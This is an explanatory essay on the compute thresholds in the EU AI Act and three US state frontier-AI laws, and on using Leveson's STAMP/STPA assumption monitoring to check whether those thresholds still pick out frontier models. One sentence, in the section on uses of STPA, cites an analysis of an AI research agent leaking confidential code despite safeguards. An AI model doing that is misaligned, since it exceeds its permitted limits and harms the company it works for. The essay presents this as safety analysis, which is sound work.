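# Monitoring the capability assumptions behind AI rules

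## How AI rules come to depend on facts about the technology

Lawmakers who regulate advanced artificial intelligence have to decide which AI models their rules will cover, and they often use a number to do it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a special class for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models like those behind ChatGPT that are capable enough to cause harm across a whole society. A model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, in addition to the duties that every provider of a general-purpose model has.

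The number goes back to 2023. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) announced the political deal on the Act on 8 December of that year. A day later, Fortune (2023) reported that, according to experts, only OpenAI's GPT-4 would automatically meet the threshold. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) named GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. By these estimates, the threshold covered between one and four models at the time. Whether it still covers the right ones depends on what developers have built since.

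The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. That standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, but the compute figure stays the same until the European Commission amends it.

AI rules depend on factual assumptions about the technology that must be true for the rules to do what lawmakers intended. AI laws rest on several such assumptions, including that risk rises with the computing power used in training, that few developers can build the most advanced models, and that developers keep their strongest models under their own control. Safety engineers have long dealt with assumptions of this kind in aircraft and chemical plants, and Nancy Leveson of MIT has proposed a method for monitoring them.

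### Compute, weights and the frontier

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while a model learns from data. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation on numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days. Some accounts of the law write "FLOPS", which usually means operations per second, but the measure is a total, not a speed.

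Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access through an app or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The difference matters to regulators because a developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model after a problem is found, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

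The frontier is the set of the most capable models in existence at a given date. The public frontier includes only released models, which can be less capable than those companies run internally.

The reason for counting computing operations, when the worry is about what a model can do, is partly practical. The California Department of Technology, which advises on the definitions in that state's AI law, must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins if the law will apply to it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute figure does well on the first two criteria, whereas a capability test needs a finished model and an agreed way of testing it.

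### Whom the main laws cover

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' acts as one regulatory template with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Two of the four laws in the table below have changed since lawmakers first passed them, so older summaries can mislead.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council and the Parliament adopted it on 29 May, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026. The amendment addressed implementation problems, such as missing technical standards, but did not change the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives that figure and has no mark of amendment.

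New York changed its law more substantially. The original RAISE Act, as described in A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them (trained with the help of the larger model or its outputs) at a compute cost above $5 million. A "large developer" was one that had trained such a model and spent over $100 million on compute in total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this spending test with a revenue test identical to California's. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer mention distilled models. The California and Illinois entries follow AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, and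 the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Compute test | Other tests of coverage | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP raises a presumption of high-impact capabilities | The Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact; no revenue test | Chapter on general-purpose models applies since August 2025 |
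| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Fuller duties for developers with over $500 million revenue in the preceding calendar year | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test; model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities exempt | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
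| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | Large developers file disclosure statements from 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

In the three states, every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

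The EU rule allows exceptions to its threshold in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge notes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also apply the rule to a model below the threshold. The state definitions allow neither exception, so the threshold alone determines which models are covered, and an error in it matters more.

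Three states also share the threshold of 10^26 operations, so if it stops identifying frontier models, it will fail in all three at once. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the figure to Executive Order 14110, the order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The American and European numbers thus both come from the last months of 2023.

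### The control loop

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), can be used to describe what goes wrong when such a figure becomes outdated. It explains accidents as failures to control a system, not only as failures of its parts. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller, which may be a person, a machine or an organisation, takes a control action on a process and receives feedback about the result. The controller's picture of the process, called the process model, links the feedback to the control action.

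A thermostat is about the simplest case. Its process model contains the current temperature, the desired temperature and perhaps a rule for how the temperature changes. When the model shows that a room is too cold, the thermostat turns on the heating. A sensor reports the rise in temperature, the thermostat updates its model, and it turns off the heating when the room reaches the desired temperature. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, holds that every controller needs four things: a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. She says the model must include how the variables relate to one another, their current values, and how the process can change. For an AI regulator, these would be how capability depends on compute, who is training what, and how quickly others can catch up with the leaders.

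Accidents often happen when people's beliefs about a system do not match its actual state. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing that the car-deck doors were shut. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses at length a closer parallel to an ageing law, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Designers and operators all believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid they used to warm the reactors, would not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once proved this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the test. During a restart the two reacted, gas built up faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The protective equipment had worked as its designers intended until the pressure became critical.

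Government belongs in the model too. Leveson's diagram of a regulated industry has legislatures at the top, followed by regulatory agencies, companies and the physical process. Laws and standards pass down through these levels, while accident reports, hearings and whistleblowers' accounts pass up. At Moerdijk, the Dutch inspectors were part of the structure that failed. They were short of resources, so they mainly checked that the company had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.

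### A regulator with an old picture

A lawmaker regulating AI can be seen as a controller. The controlled process is the development and release of AI models, the control actions are the legal duties, and the feedback is incident reports, risk assessments and any other information that reaches the government. Officials hold part of the process model in their heads, but part of it is written into the statute, as a threshold such as 10^26. This makes a law more like an automatic controller, which has its model built into its logic, than a human one, and officials may have to apply a threshold they know is out of date.

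Leveson distinguishes four wrong actions that follow from a faulty process model: the controller gives an unsafe or incorrect command, fails to give a necessary one, gives a potentially correct one at the wrong time, or stops one too soon or applies it too long. Each could plausibly happen with a compute threshold. If training became so cheap that dozens of ordinary firms passed 10^26 operations with models well behind the frontier, they would all have to publish and report as though they led the field. If a developer reached a dangerous level of capability with a tenth of that compute, it would have no obligations under the three state acts.

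The second error is harder to notice because of where the feedback comes from. Developers and the public can both report "critical safety incidents" to California, but the definition covers only incidents involving frontier models, so harm from a model below the threshold does not qualify, however serious. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their other models but does not require it. Most of what the state learns through this channel will therefore concern developers it already knows about.

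Rules can also be slow to reflect changes in the facts they depend on. The state revenue test has what control engineers call feedback delay, which occurs when a sensor takes readings only at intervals. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March does not count as a large one until the following January. That is a long wait in a field where a company can release several models in a year. Legislation adds a longer delay. Leveson observes that standards can take years to develop or change, which may keep them behind current technology.

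She usually remedies such delays by handing some decisions to a lower level of the hierarchy, where information arrives sooner. The state laws do this in part. A large developer sets its own capability thresholds within its safety framework and must review the framework at least once a year. This lets the content of the duties keep up with the technology to some degree, but the test for who has those duties stays in the statute and can't adjust in the same way.

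*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters for AI, values STAMP for bringing regulation and management into the engineering analysis, but leaves open whether it is as useful for AI systems. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) used a STAMP-based method with eight participants to map how a Dutch municipality governs a welfare-eligibility tool. They found hazards, such as people's inability to contest wrongful decisions, that the city's public register of algorithms alone would not have revealed. They also stress that choosing what to include in such a map is partly political. That caution applies even more to a national or state legislature, whose many members do not share a single view. The loop still has a modest use in this setting, because it shows where a factual belief enters a rule and what information could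 correct it.

### Telling a premise from a goal or a value judgement

Leveson's distinction between a controller's goal and its model also helps with reading a statute. A goal is what lawmakers want to bring about, and a value judgement is a view about what matters, or how much. Neither becomes false when the technology changes, though people may come to reject it. A premise can turn out to be false, so a working test for identifying one is to ask what observation would disprove it.

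SB 53 contains a goal, a definition and factual premises. The California legislature's goal, stated in its findings, was to track the most advanced AI systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and no measurement could show that 50 was the wrong number. The premises are that models above 10^26 operations are the ones at the frontier and that smaller companies are behind it, and a survey of existing models could show that either is false.

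A legal definition cannot be false, but it can fail to serve its purpose. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legislature stated the purpose of this definition when it asked for advice on keeping the term up to date "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier" of AI development. Few statutes state a threshold and its purpose together, and when they don't, readers have to infer the assumption behind the threshold.

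People can also agree on a premise and disagree about the rule. Hacker's count of models above the EU threshold in December 2023 was close to that of Fortune's experts, yet he called the threshold of 10^25 too high. Better data on training runs would not have settled his objection, which was about how many models the law should cover. But a later finding that forty models had passed the threshold would have helped show whether it still singled out the most advanced ones.

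Lawmakers sometimes acknowledge that a premise behind a rule may stop being true. The California legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The finding does not specify what evidence would show that the legislation was needed.

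## Leveson's method of monitoring assumptions

Safety engineers, like lawmakers, need to know what evidence would show that an assumption no longer holds. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes deciding in advance which assumptions to watch, how to watch them and what to do when one fails.

Leveson developed her method in response to decades of disappointing work, much of it in the petrochemical industry, on general warning signs such as maintenance backlogs and leaks. Companies had hoped that a few such measures would predict accidents at any plant, but she suspected that no universal set exists. In 2026 she added that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades. In her method, engineers list the assumptions on which they judged a particular system safe, then look for signs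 that one of them was always wrong or has since become wrong.

### An idea from military planning

Leveson took some of the ideas and vocabulary from assumption-based planning, which the American research institute RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Army wanted to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead and originally did this by extending current trends. That method works badly in very uncertain times, and the Soviet bloc was collapsing while RAND did its work. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) therefore starts from the assumptions in the existing plan, which planners can know. The planners pick out the important assumptions, ask which of them could fail within the planning period and choose warning signs for those. They then decide what to do now to protect an assumption or prepare for its failure.

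Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the steps with a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, a free table and a car that starts. Any serious plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them harmless, so Dewar concentrates on those that are both vulnerable and "load-bearing", meaning that the plan's success depends heavily on them. In the dinner example, a forecast of rain that morning would be a warning sign.

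Leveson adapted these terms for safety engineering. The examples in the table are hers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leading indicator | A warning sign that an assumption has failed or is becoming more vulnerable | Safety approvals at NASA start to take longer |
| Shaping action | A step that keeps an assumption true | A drying agent keeps moisture, and so corrosion, out of a tank |
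| Hedging action | A step that prepares for an assumption failing | An audit looks at whether operators still follow the procedures |
| Signpost | A foreseen change that already has a planned response | New construction at a plant sets off a safety review |
| Assumption checking | Asking, while the system is running, whether its assumptions still hold | Engineers check whether the skies have become more crowded than a design allowed for |

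Dewar and Leveson use "signpost" differently. Dewar's signpost is any warning sign that an assumption may be failing, which is nearly the same as Leveson's leading indicator. Leveson uses the word only for changes that designers can foresee, and relies on assumption checking to catch the ones they can't.

Leveson also draws a less clear line between shaping and hedging than Dewar does. She classes whatever designers build in beforehand as shaping and whatever responds to feedback during operation as hedging, so she counts an evacuation plan as shaping even though its purpose is to cope with a failure. By Dewar's simpler test, repairing an unreliable car is shaping, and arranging another way to reach the restaurant is hedging. The AI Act does not use the term "hedging", but by that test the European Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold is a hedging action, since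 it lets the EU cover a dangerous model even if compute stops tracking capability.

### From an assumption to an indicator

Leveson's main worked example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that most airliners carry. It reads signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft and, when two are on course to collide, tells the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS had to protect any two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots. The specification explains beside this figure that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so two meeting head-on close at twice that speed. TCAS also had to work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The engineers assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years.

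Like a compute threshold, the traffic figure is a fixed number based on a forecast. But because the TCAS engineers wrote the forecast down, their successors know what to check and can trace which parts of the design to recalculate if it proves wrong.

Some of the assumptions are about people. Pilots can switch off the instructions to climb or descend, so that TCAS does not distract them during critical moments of take-off and landing. The designers assumed that pilots would use this option only then. The option created a new hazard, that pilots might switch off the instructions at other times, so someone has to monitor whether the assumption holds.

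To find such assumptions systematically, Leveson uses a hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which applies her accident model, STAMP. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazardous states could lead to them, and draw the control loops that are supposed to prevent those states. They then ask how each control action could become unsafe and what could cause that. Every safeguard against one of these causes depends on assumptions, which fall into three types:

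- The models and assumptions behind the original design were correct.
- People build, operate and maintain the system as its designers assumed.
- Later changes, in the system or in its environment, do not violate the assumptions.

The explosion at Moerdijk came from a change of the last kind, in the catalyst's composition. For a compute threshold, the same division means asking whether compute tracked risk when lawmakers chose the figure, whether developers count their compute as the law expects, and whether newer training methods have since weakened the link between compute and risk.

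For each indicator, engineers record the assumption it belongs to, how and when they will check the indicator, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. Leveson illustrates this with the Independent Technical Authority, which NASA set up after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* so that safety decisions would be independent of cost and schedule. The assumption is that the authority will give an independent assessment. It could fail if approvals took so long that engineers began to work around them, so the indicator is the time that approvals take. Someone is assigned to collect the figures, and if the time rises significantly, a review finds out why and proposes ways to shorten it. The example does not specify when to check the figures or how large a rise is significant, and a similar record for a law would have to specify both.

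### Vulnerability instead of likelihood

No organisation can monitor everything, so it has to choose. Engineers usually choose by risk, which combines the severity of an event with its likelihood, but Leveson distrusts estimates of likelihood. Her example is the lithium-ion battery in the Boeing 787. The estimate was one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimated rate. Two failures are a small sample, but bad luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of two or more in that time would have been about one in 74,000 if the estimate had been right and failures were independent.

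She gives several reasons why such estimates go wrong. They often leave out operators' mistakes, poor management decisions and sometimes software, because nobody can put a rate on them. New technology has no track record. Many failures are not random, since a design error causes the same trouble whenever the right conditions arise. After accidents, investigators commonly find that someone had identified the hazard and dismissed it as too unlikely.

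Leveson therefore asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and allows only two answers, possible and impossible. An assumption that could fail is a candidate for monitoring, though not necessarily for costly protection. Dewar and colleagues had already pointed out that the question needs a time horizon, because without one every assumption is vulnerable. An aircraft has an expected service life, but a statute may have no expiry date, so somebody would have to choose the period, perhaps the time until the next scheduled review.

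Leveson concedes that one can reasonably argue that vulnerability is likelihood under another name, but answers that a yes-or-no judgement leaves less room for error than a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million. That is true, but her own account still uses likelihood. She would ignore the possibility of a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which could happen, because it is implausible enough to treat as impossible. She also writes of assumptions whose vulnerability is truly low, which two categories cannot express. Dewar and colleagues use probability openly when a list of vulnerable assumptions grows too long. They advise planners to drop the pairs of assumption and threat with the lowest risk, roughly importance multiplied by the probability of failure, though they would rather planners resisted cutting the list at this stage.

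Leveson's order of work withstands the objection. Analysts commonly estimate a hazard's likelihood before working out what could cause it, and may then drop the hazard for good. Leveson has them work out the causes first, and ranks indicators by the severity of the hazards behind them. That order suits assumptions about AI, because there is seldom enough history to estimate how often they fail. The yes-or-no test will not shorten the list much, however. Most assumptions about AI could plausibly fail within a few years, so analysts would have to sort the list mainly by severity.

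### The Überlingen collision

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. Responsibility for how a pilot should respond to an imminent collision was shared by the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS), the air traffic controller, and the airline, which wrote the procedures and trained the crews. The designers of TCAS had no practical way to send its instructions to the controller automatically, so they knew the controller might give conflicting ones. They decided that the pilot should obey TCAS immediately while the co-pilot radioed the controller to report the instruction.

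As Leveson describes it, this arrangement depended on three assumptions that did not hold in the collision:

- Two controllers would be on duty. At the Swiss centre handling the aircraft, this had not been true at night for some time.
- The airline would train its pilots to obey TCAS when it conflicted with a controller. The airline involved had not done so for a long time. Apparently nobody had the job of making sure that it did, or whoever had the job was not doing it.
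- Pilots would in fact obey TCAS in such a conflict. Nobody had ever checked, so it is unknown whether pilots had disobeyed it before.

Maintenance that night had also disabled the alarm that sounds when two aircraft get too close, and the controller did not know this.

Two of the three assumptions had therefore failed well before the accident, and checking the night rosters and the airline's training records would have revealed both failures. Such checks take little effort, but Leveson selected the assumptions after an investigation had shown which ones mattered. Before the collision, the people doing the monitoring would have had to pick them out from all the others in the design and then persuade somebody to act. Leveson acknowledges that weak signals often look like noise until an accident has happened.

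Leveson calls the kind of problem behind the training failure a coordination risk, in which each of several controllers assumes that another is doing a job, so nobody does it. The three American states that share a threshold of 10^26 operations could fail in the same way if each expects another to check whether the threshold still works.

### Deciding the response in advance

Detecting a failed assumption is of little use if nobody acts on it. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, an audit recorded most of the practices that would lead to the disaster, including leaking valves and bad pressure gauges, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical at a safe temperature, it also raised the alarm's temperature threshold, and so lost its early warning. Many years before the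 space shuttle *Challenger*'s fatal flight, researchers had disproved the crucial assumption that the rocket's seals would fail independently of each other, but the result never entered the database at the NASA centre that made the launch decision.

Leveson attributes some of this inaction to "defensive avoidance", the tendency to rationalise away a subject that is stressful or conflicts with other pressing goals. People may dispute an indicator's accuracy or fail to take it seriously. She recommends writing the action plan, and the trigger for it, while the assumption still appears sound. People can then agree on what should happen without having to admit a mistake or give up a deadline, and the organisation only has to carry out the plan when the indicator changes.

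Leveson adds that an independent organisation may need to be responsible for monitoring and action, because project managers are under conflicting pressures. The same reasoning applies to government, where an agency that has defended a threshold in public, or a ministry that wants to attract AI companies, has a reason to doubt evidence that the threshold no longer works. Advance plans and independent monitors are plausible remedies given what psychologists know about bias, but Leveson does not report any test of whether they reduce avoidance in practice.

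The organisation must also learn from the programme's failures. After an unexpected accident, it asks whether it lacked the right indicator, had one but did not check it, or received a warning and ignored it, because each failure needs a different fix.

### Trials at a water plant and at NASA

Two trials provide most of the evidence that the method is practical. One tested EWaSAP, an extension of STPA by Ioannis Dokas and colleagues. After the usual hazard analysis, the analyst defines what data would reveal a broken assumption and what kind of sensor could detect it. EWaSAP also adds an "awareness action", by which one controller warns others about what it has detected. The Irish Environmental Protection Agency funded the underlying project to help organisations anticipate accidents and failures (Dokas, 2014, *Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis*).

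At a drinking-water treatment plant, the analysis produced 43 warning signs, six that staff already used and 37 that were new. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. The trial shows that a structured search can find signs that experienced people have not listed. It does not show whether any of the 14 ever gave a useful warning, or how many false alarms they caused. EWaSAP also concentrates on physical indicators, as Leveson notes, whereas premises about AI mostly concern markets, companies and research.

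The other trial tested an early version of the method on an organisation, NASA's Independent Technical Authority. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) began with four ways the authority could go wrong: it could approve unsafe decisions, block safe ones, take too long, or make good decisions that had too little effect. They applied these to each part of the organisation and found 250 risks, which they sorted into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and those that standard processes could handle.

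Leveson defends the length of the list by comparing it with the 600 metrics the shuttle programme collected every month before the loss of *Columbia*, none of which helped to predict it. The comparison is loose, because the list contains risks rather than monthly measurements. Her better argument is that shaping and hedging actions could deal with most of the 250 risks, so only a minority needed continual assessment.

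Dulac and colleagues also built a computer simulation of the shuttle programme to see which indicators would give early warning. They ran it 200 times, varying the authority's characteristics by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs the authority kept risk low for a long time, and in the rest the authority collapsed after a promising start. The number of accumulated waivers (permissions to depart from a safety requirement) was a natural indicator, but it rose noticeably only when risk was already climbing fast. The number of problems under investigation responded sooner, and the authority's ability to keep recruiting the best engineers also looked promising as an indicator. An indicator can thus track an assumption accurately and still give warning too late. The researchers said they would need to do more work to find out how well any of these indicators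 performed in the real organisation.

The evidence that this works as a general method is thin. It comes from one plant, one simulated organisation and Leveson's experience of documenting the assumptions behind TCAS, which she says did not take unreasonable effort. She took part in two of the three. She calls the TCAS experience anecdotal and "clearly not scientific proof", and asks for more careful evaluations. Eleven years later, she still described assumption-based indicators as something she had proposed, and wrote that scientific evaluations of the new safety tools in general "are beginning".

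The older planning method does not fill the gap. Dewar and colleagues held that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that the fairer test is whether planners find it useful. Dewar admits that prevented surprises are hard to count, but reports that a typical exercise uncovers at least one or two important assumptions that the planners had not noticed. In late 2000, for instance, an exercise found that a manufacturer's plans assumed continued economic growth. The company's head of planning agreed that it should consider a downturn, but the market fell before it had fully done so, leaving it too little time to prepare properly.

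### Uses of STPA on AI

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI, though mainly to the systems themselves and the companies that build them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines how an AI agent doing research inside a company might leak confidential code despite the company's safeguards. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. At the time, the safety frameworks of frontier developers mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

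Earlier work, as Mylius summarises it, had a similar focus. Dobbe (2022) and Koessler and Schuett (2023) argued for using STPA in AI safety, Rismani and colleagues (2024) applied it to narrow AI systems, and Ayvali (2025) extended it to the wider development process. De Troya and colleagues came closer to government by studying a Dutch municipality's welfare tool, but they did not test whether the factual beliefs behind a law are still true.

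So far as these accounts show, none of this work treats the premises of a statute as assumptions to monitor. In Mylius's analysis, breaking the law or being fined is a possible loss to the company. Using Leveson's indicators to check a legal threshold is therefore a new application, though her method allows for it. Leveson includes flawed regulatory decisions among the causes of accidents that STPA can uncover, and says that the same process can manage risks other than those to safety. Her examples are a study of programme risks in capturing and storing carbon dioxide and another on the loss of quality in complex designs.

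## Finding the premises in a law and writing them down

The TCAS engineers wrote their traffic forecast beside the figure that depended on it. Lawmakers rarely do the same, so anyone who wants to monitor an AI law must first work out its premises from the text. The following steps adapt Leveson's method to statutes, though no AI law requires anyone to take them:

1. Choose one provision and note whom it covers, what they must do and when.
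2. State its purpose, in the lawmakers' own words if they gave any. Label an inferred purpose as an inference.
3. Suppose that everyone obeys the provision and it still does not achieve its purpose, and work out how that could happen. Each plausible way points to something that has to be true of the technology.
4. Rewrite that as a claim that evidence could contradict, which usually means adding a quantity, a period and a limit.

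California's SB 53, for example, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Part of the legislature's purpose was to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems. But in AGORA's copy of the statute, "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a company that used its strongest model only internally could go a year without publishing such a report on it. The duty serves its purpose only if most of the danger comes from released models. That premise could be written as a testable claim: "In any year, fewer than one in ten critical safety incidents involve internal use." The one-in-ten limit is only illustrative. California will have some of the data needed to test the claim, because incident reports to the state must include whether the incident was associated with internal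 use.

Researchers have already identified some of the premises behind compute rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds at least three in the EU threshold: that training compute can be reliably measured or reported, that the threshold separates high-risk from lower-risk systems, and that it will stay useful as the field advances. The paper also finds that the UK's voluntary testing of new models depends on developers continuing to take part. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.) lists six properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Compute tracks performance and risk, is necessary for training any model, is quantifiable, can be estimated by developers before training, can be verified by others afterwards, and costs so much in frontier amounts that a threshold spares small companies and academics. Each of these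 could become a premise in a register, but most would first need a limit beyond which the premise counts as false. For example, someone would have to decide how many models the threshold can misclassify before it no longer counts as separating high-risk from lower-risk systems.

### Premises that lawmakers have half stated

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 111* gives the reasoning behind the compute threshold. It states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. It describes compute itself more cautiously, as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. It also describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted for changes such as better algorithms and more efficient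 hardware. The recital thus contains a standard, a date and two ways the premise could fail, but it doesn't specify how strong a predictor has to be.

The next recital is more complete because it gives a reason for its premise. Providers can know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold, because training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance (*Recital 112*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing depends on this premise.

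California's legislature stated an aim for each of its main definitions when it asked for yearly advice on keeping them current. The aims appear in section 22757.14(a), as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025). Setting them beside the legal tests reveals the premises:

| Term | Aim | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Models at the frontier of AI development | More than 10^26 operations in training |
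| Frontier developer | Developers of such models who are "themselves at the frontier" | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above that figure |
| Large frontier developer | Well-resourced frontier developers | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year |

In each row, the premise is that the test picks out the models or companies that the aim describes. Because of the word "themselves" in the second row, a company that passed 10^26 operations while remaining far behind the leaders would meet the test without being the kind of developer the legislature had in mind.

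New York and Illinois use the same tests but do not state these aims. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill to amend the RAISE Act, opens with ten findings that largely repeat California's. It omits California's findings about tracking the frontier while sparing smaller companies, and about the risk that models behind the frontier may pose later. The Illinois General Assembly's act goes from its short title to its definitions, with no findings in between. Because the three laws follow one template, California's aims are a reasonable guess at what the other two legislatures wanted, but a register should label them as a guess.

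Regulators sometimes state premises too, and may do so more precisely than legislatures. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's systemic-risk model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that put the original in that class. For a threshold of 10^25, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. According to Out-Law News, the EU's AI Office assumed that no existing modification was that large. One example would disprove this. But the assumption covered only modifications in operation at the time, so someone would have to repeat the check as companies spend more on adapting models.

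Another place to look is the impact assessment, the study of likely effects that the Commission usually publishes with a major proposal. The AI Act's assessment is of little help with the compute threshold, because it covered the original proposal, which did not contain the threshold. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) recounts that the Commission first built the Act around particular uses of AI, and that lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models after systems such as ChatGPT emerged.

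The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, had supported work on the Act since 2020. But it began studying the technical questions in this chapter only after the political deal of December 2023, and concluded that more scientific work was needed. Even the experts it later commissioned had to infer the reason for the 10^25 figure. Their paper, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), says lawmakers "likely" chose it to capture models matching the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

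### Article 51(2) as four claims

Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, by presumption, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The purpose is to identify models that present systemic risk, which lawmakers attributed to particularly high capabilities. Everyone could follow this rule exactly and still end up with the wrong list of models. The threshold might include models that are not especially capable or leave out models that are. People might disagree about which side of it a model falls on. Or it might work now and stop working before anyone revisits it. Each possibility gives a claim to test:

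- **False alarms:** At least half of the models above 10^25 operations have capabilities close to those of the most advanced models.
- **Misses:** No more than one in ten of the models with such capabilities is below 10^25 operations.
- **Measurability:** A provider and an independent expert, counting separately, would place at least 95 percent of models on the same side of the threshold.
- **Durability:** The three claims above will remain true until the Commission next reviews the figure.

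The limits are illustrative, since the Act sets none.

False alarms and misses need separate claims because a threshold can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that 40 models are above the threshold, but only ten of them are close to the frontier, and that one more model close to the frontier is below it. The other 30 models above the threshold are false alarms, which make up 75 percent of the models covered. The threshold misses one of the 11 models close to the frontier, or about 9 percent. An official who asked only whether the law covered the best models would be satisfied, even though the providers of the 30 false alarms would have reason to object.

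The two errors also grow for different reasons. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations in 2023 will always be above that figure, even after it falls behind the most advanced models. A fixed threshold therefore tends to produce more false alarms as models age, unless providers withdraw the old ones. Misses become more common when developers learn to get the same capability from less compute.

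The Act's exceptions for individual models and the public list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish could provide easy-to-collect indicators of both errors. A rise in successful challenges by providers would suggest more false alarms, and a rise in designations by the Commission would suggest more misses. A low number of successful challenges would be weaker evidence that false alarms are rare, because the provider has to prove its case and may find it easier to comply.

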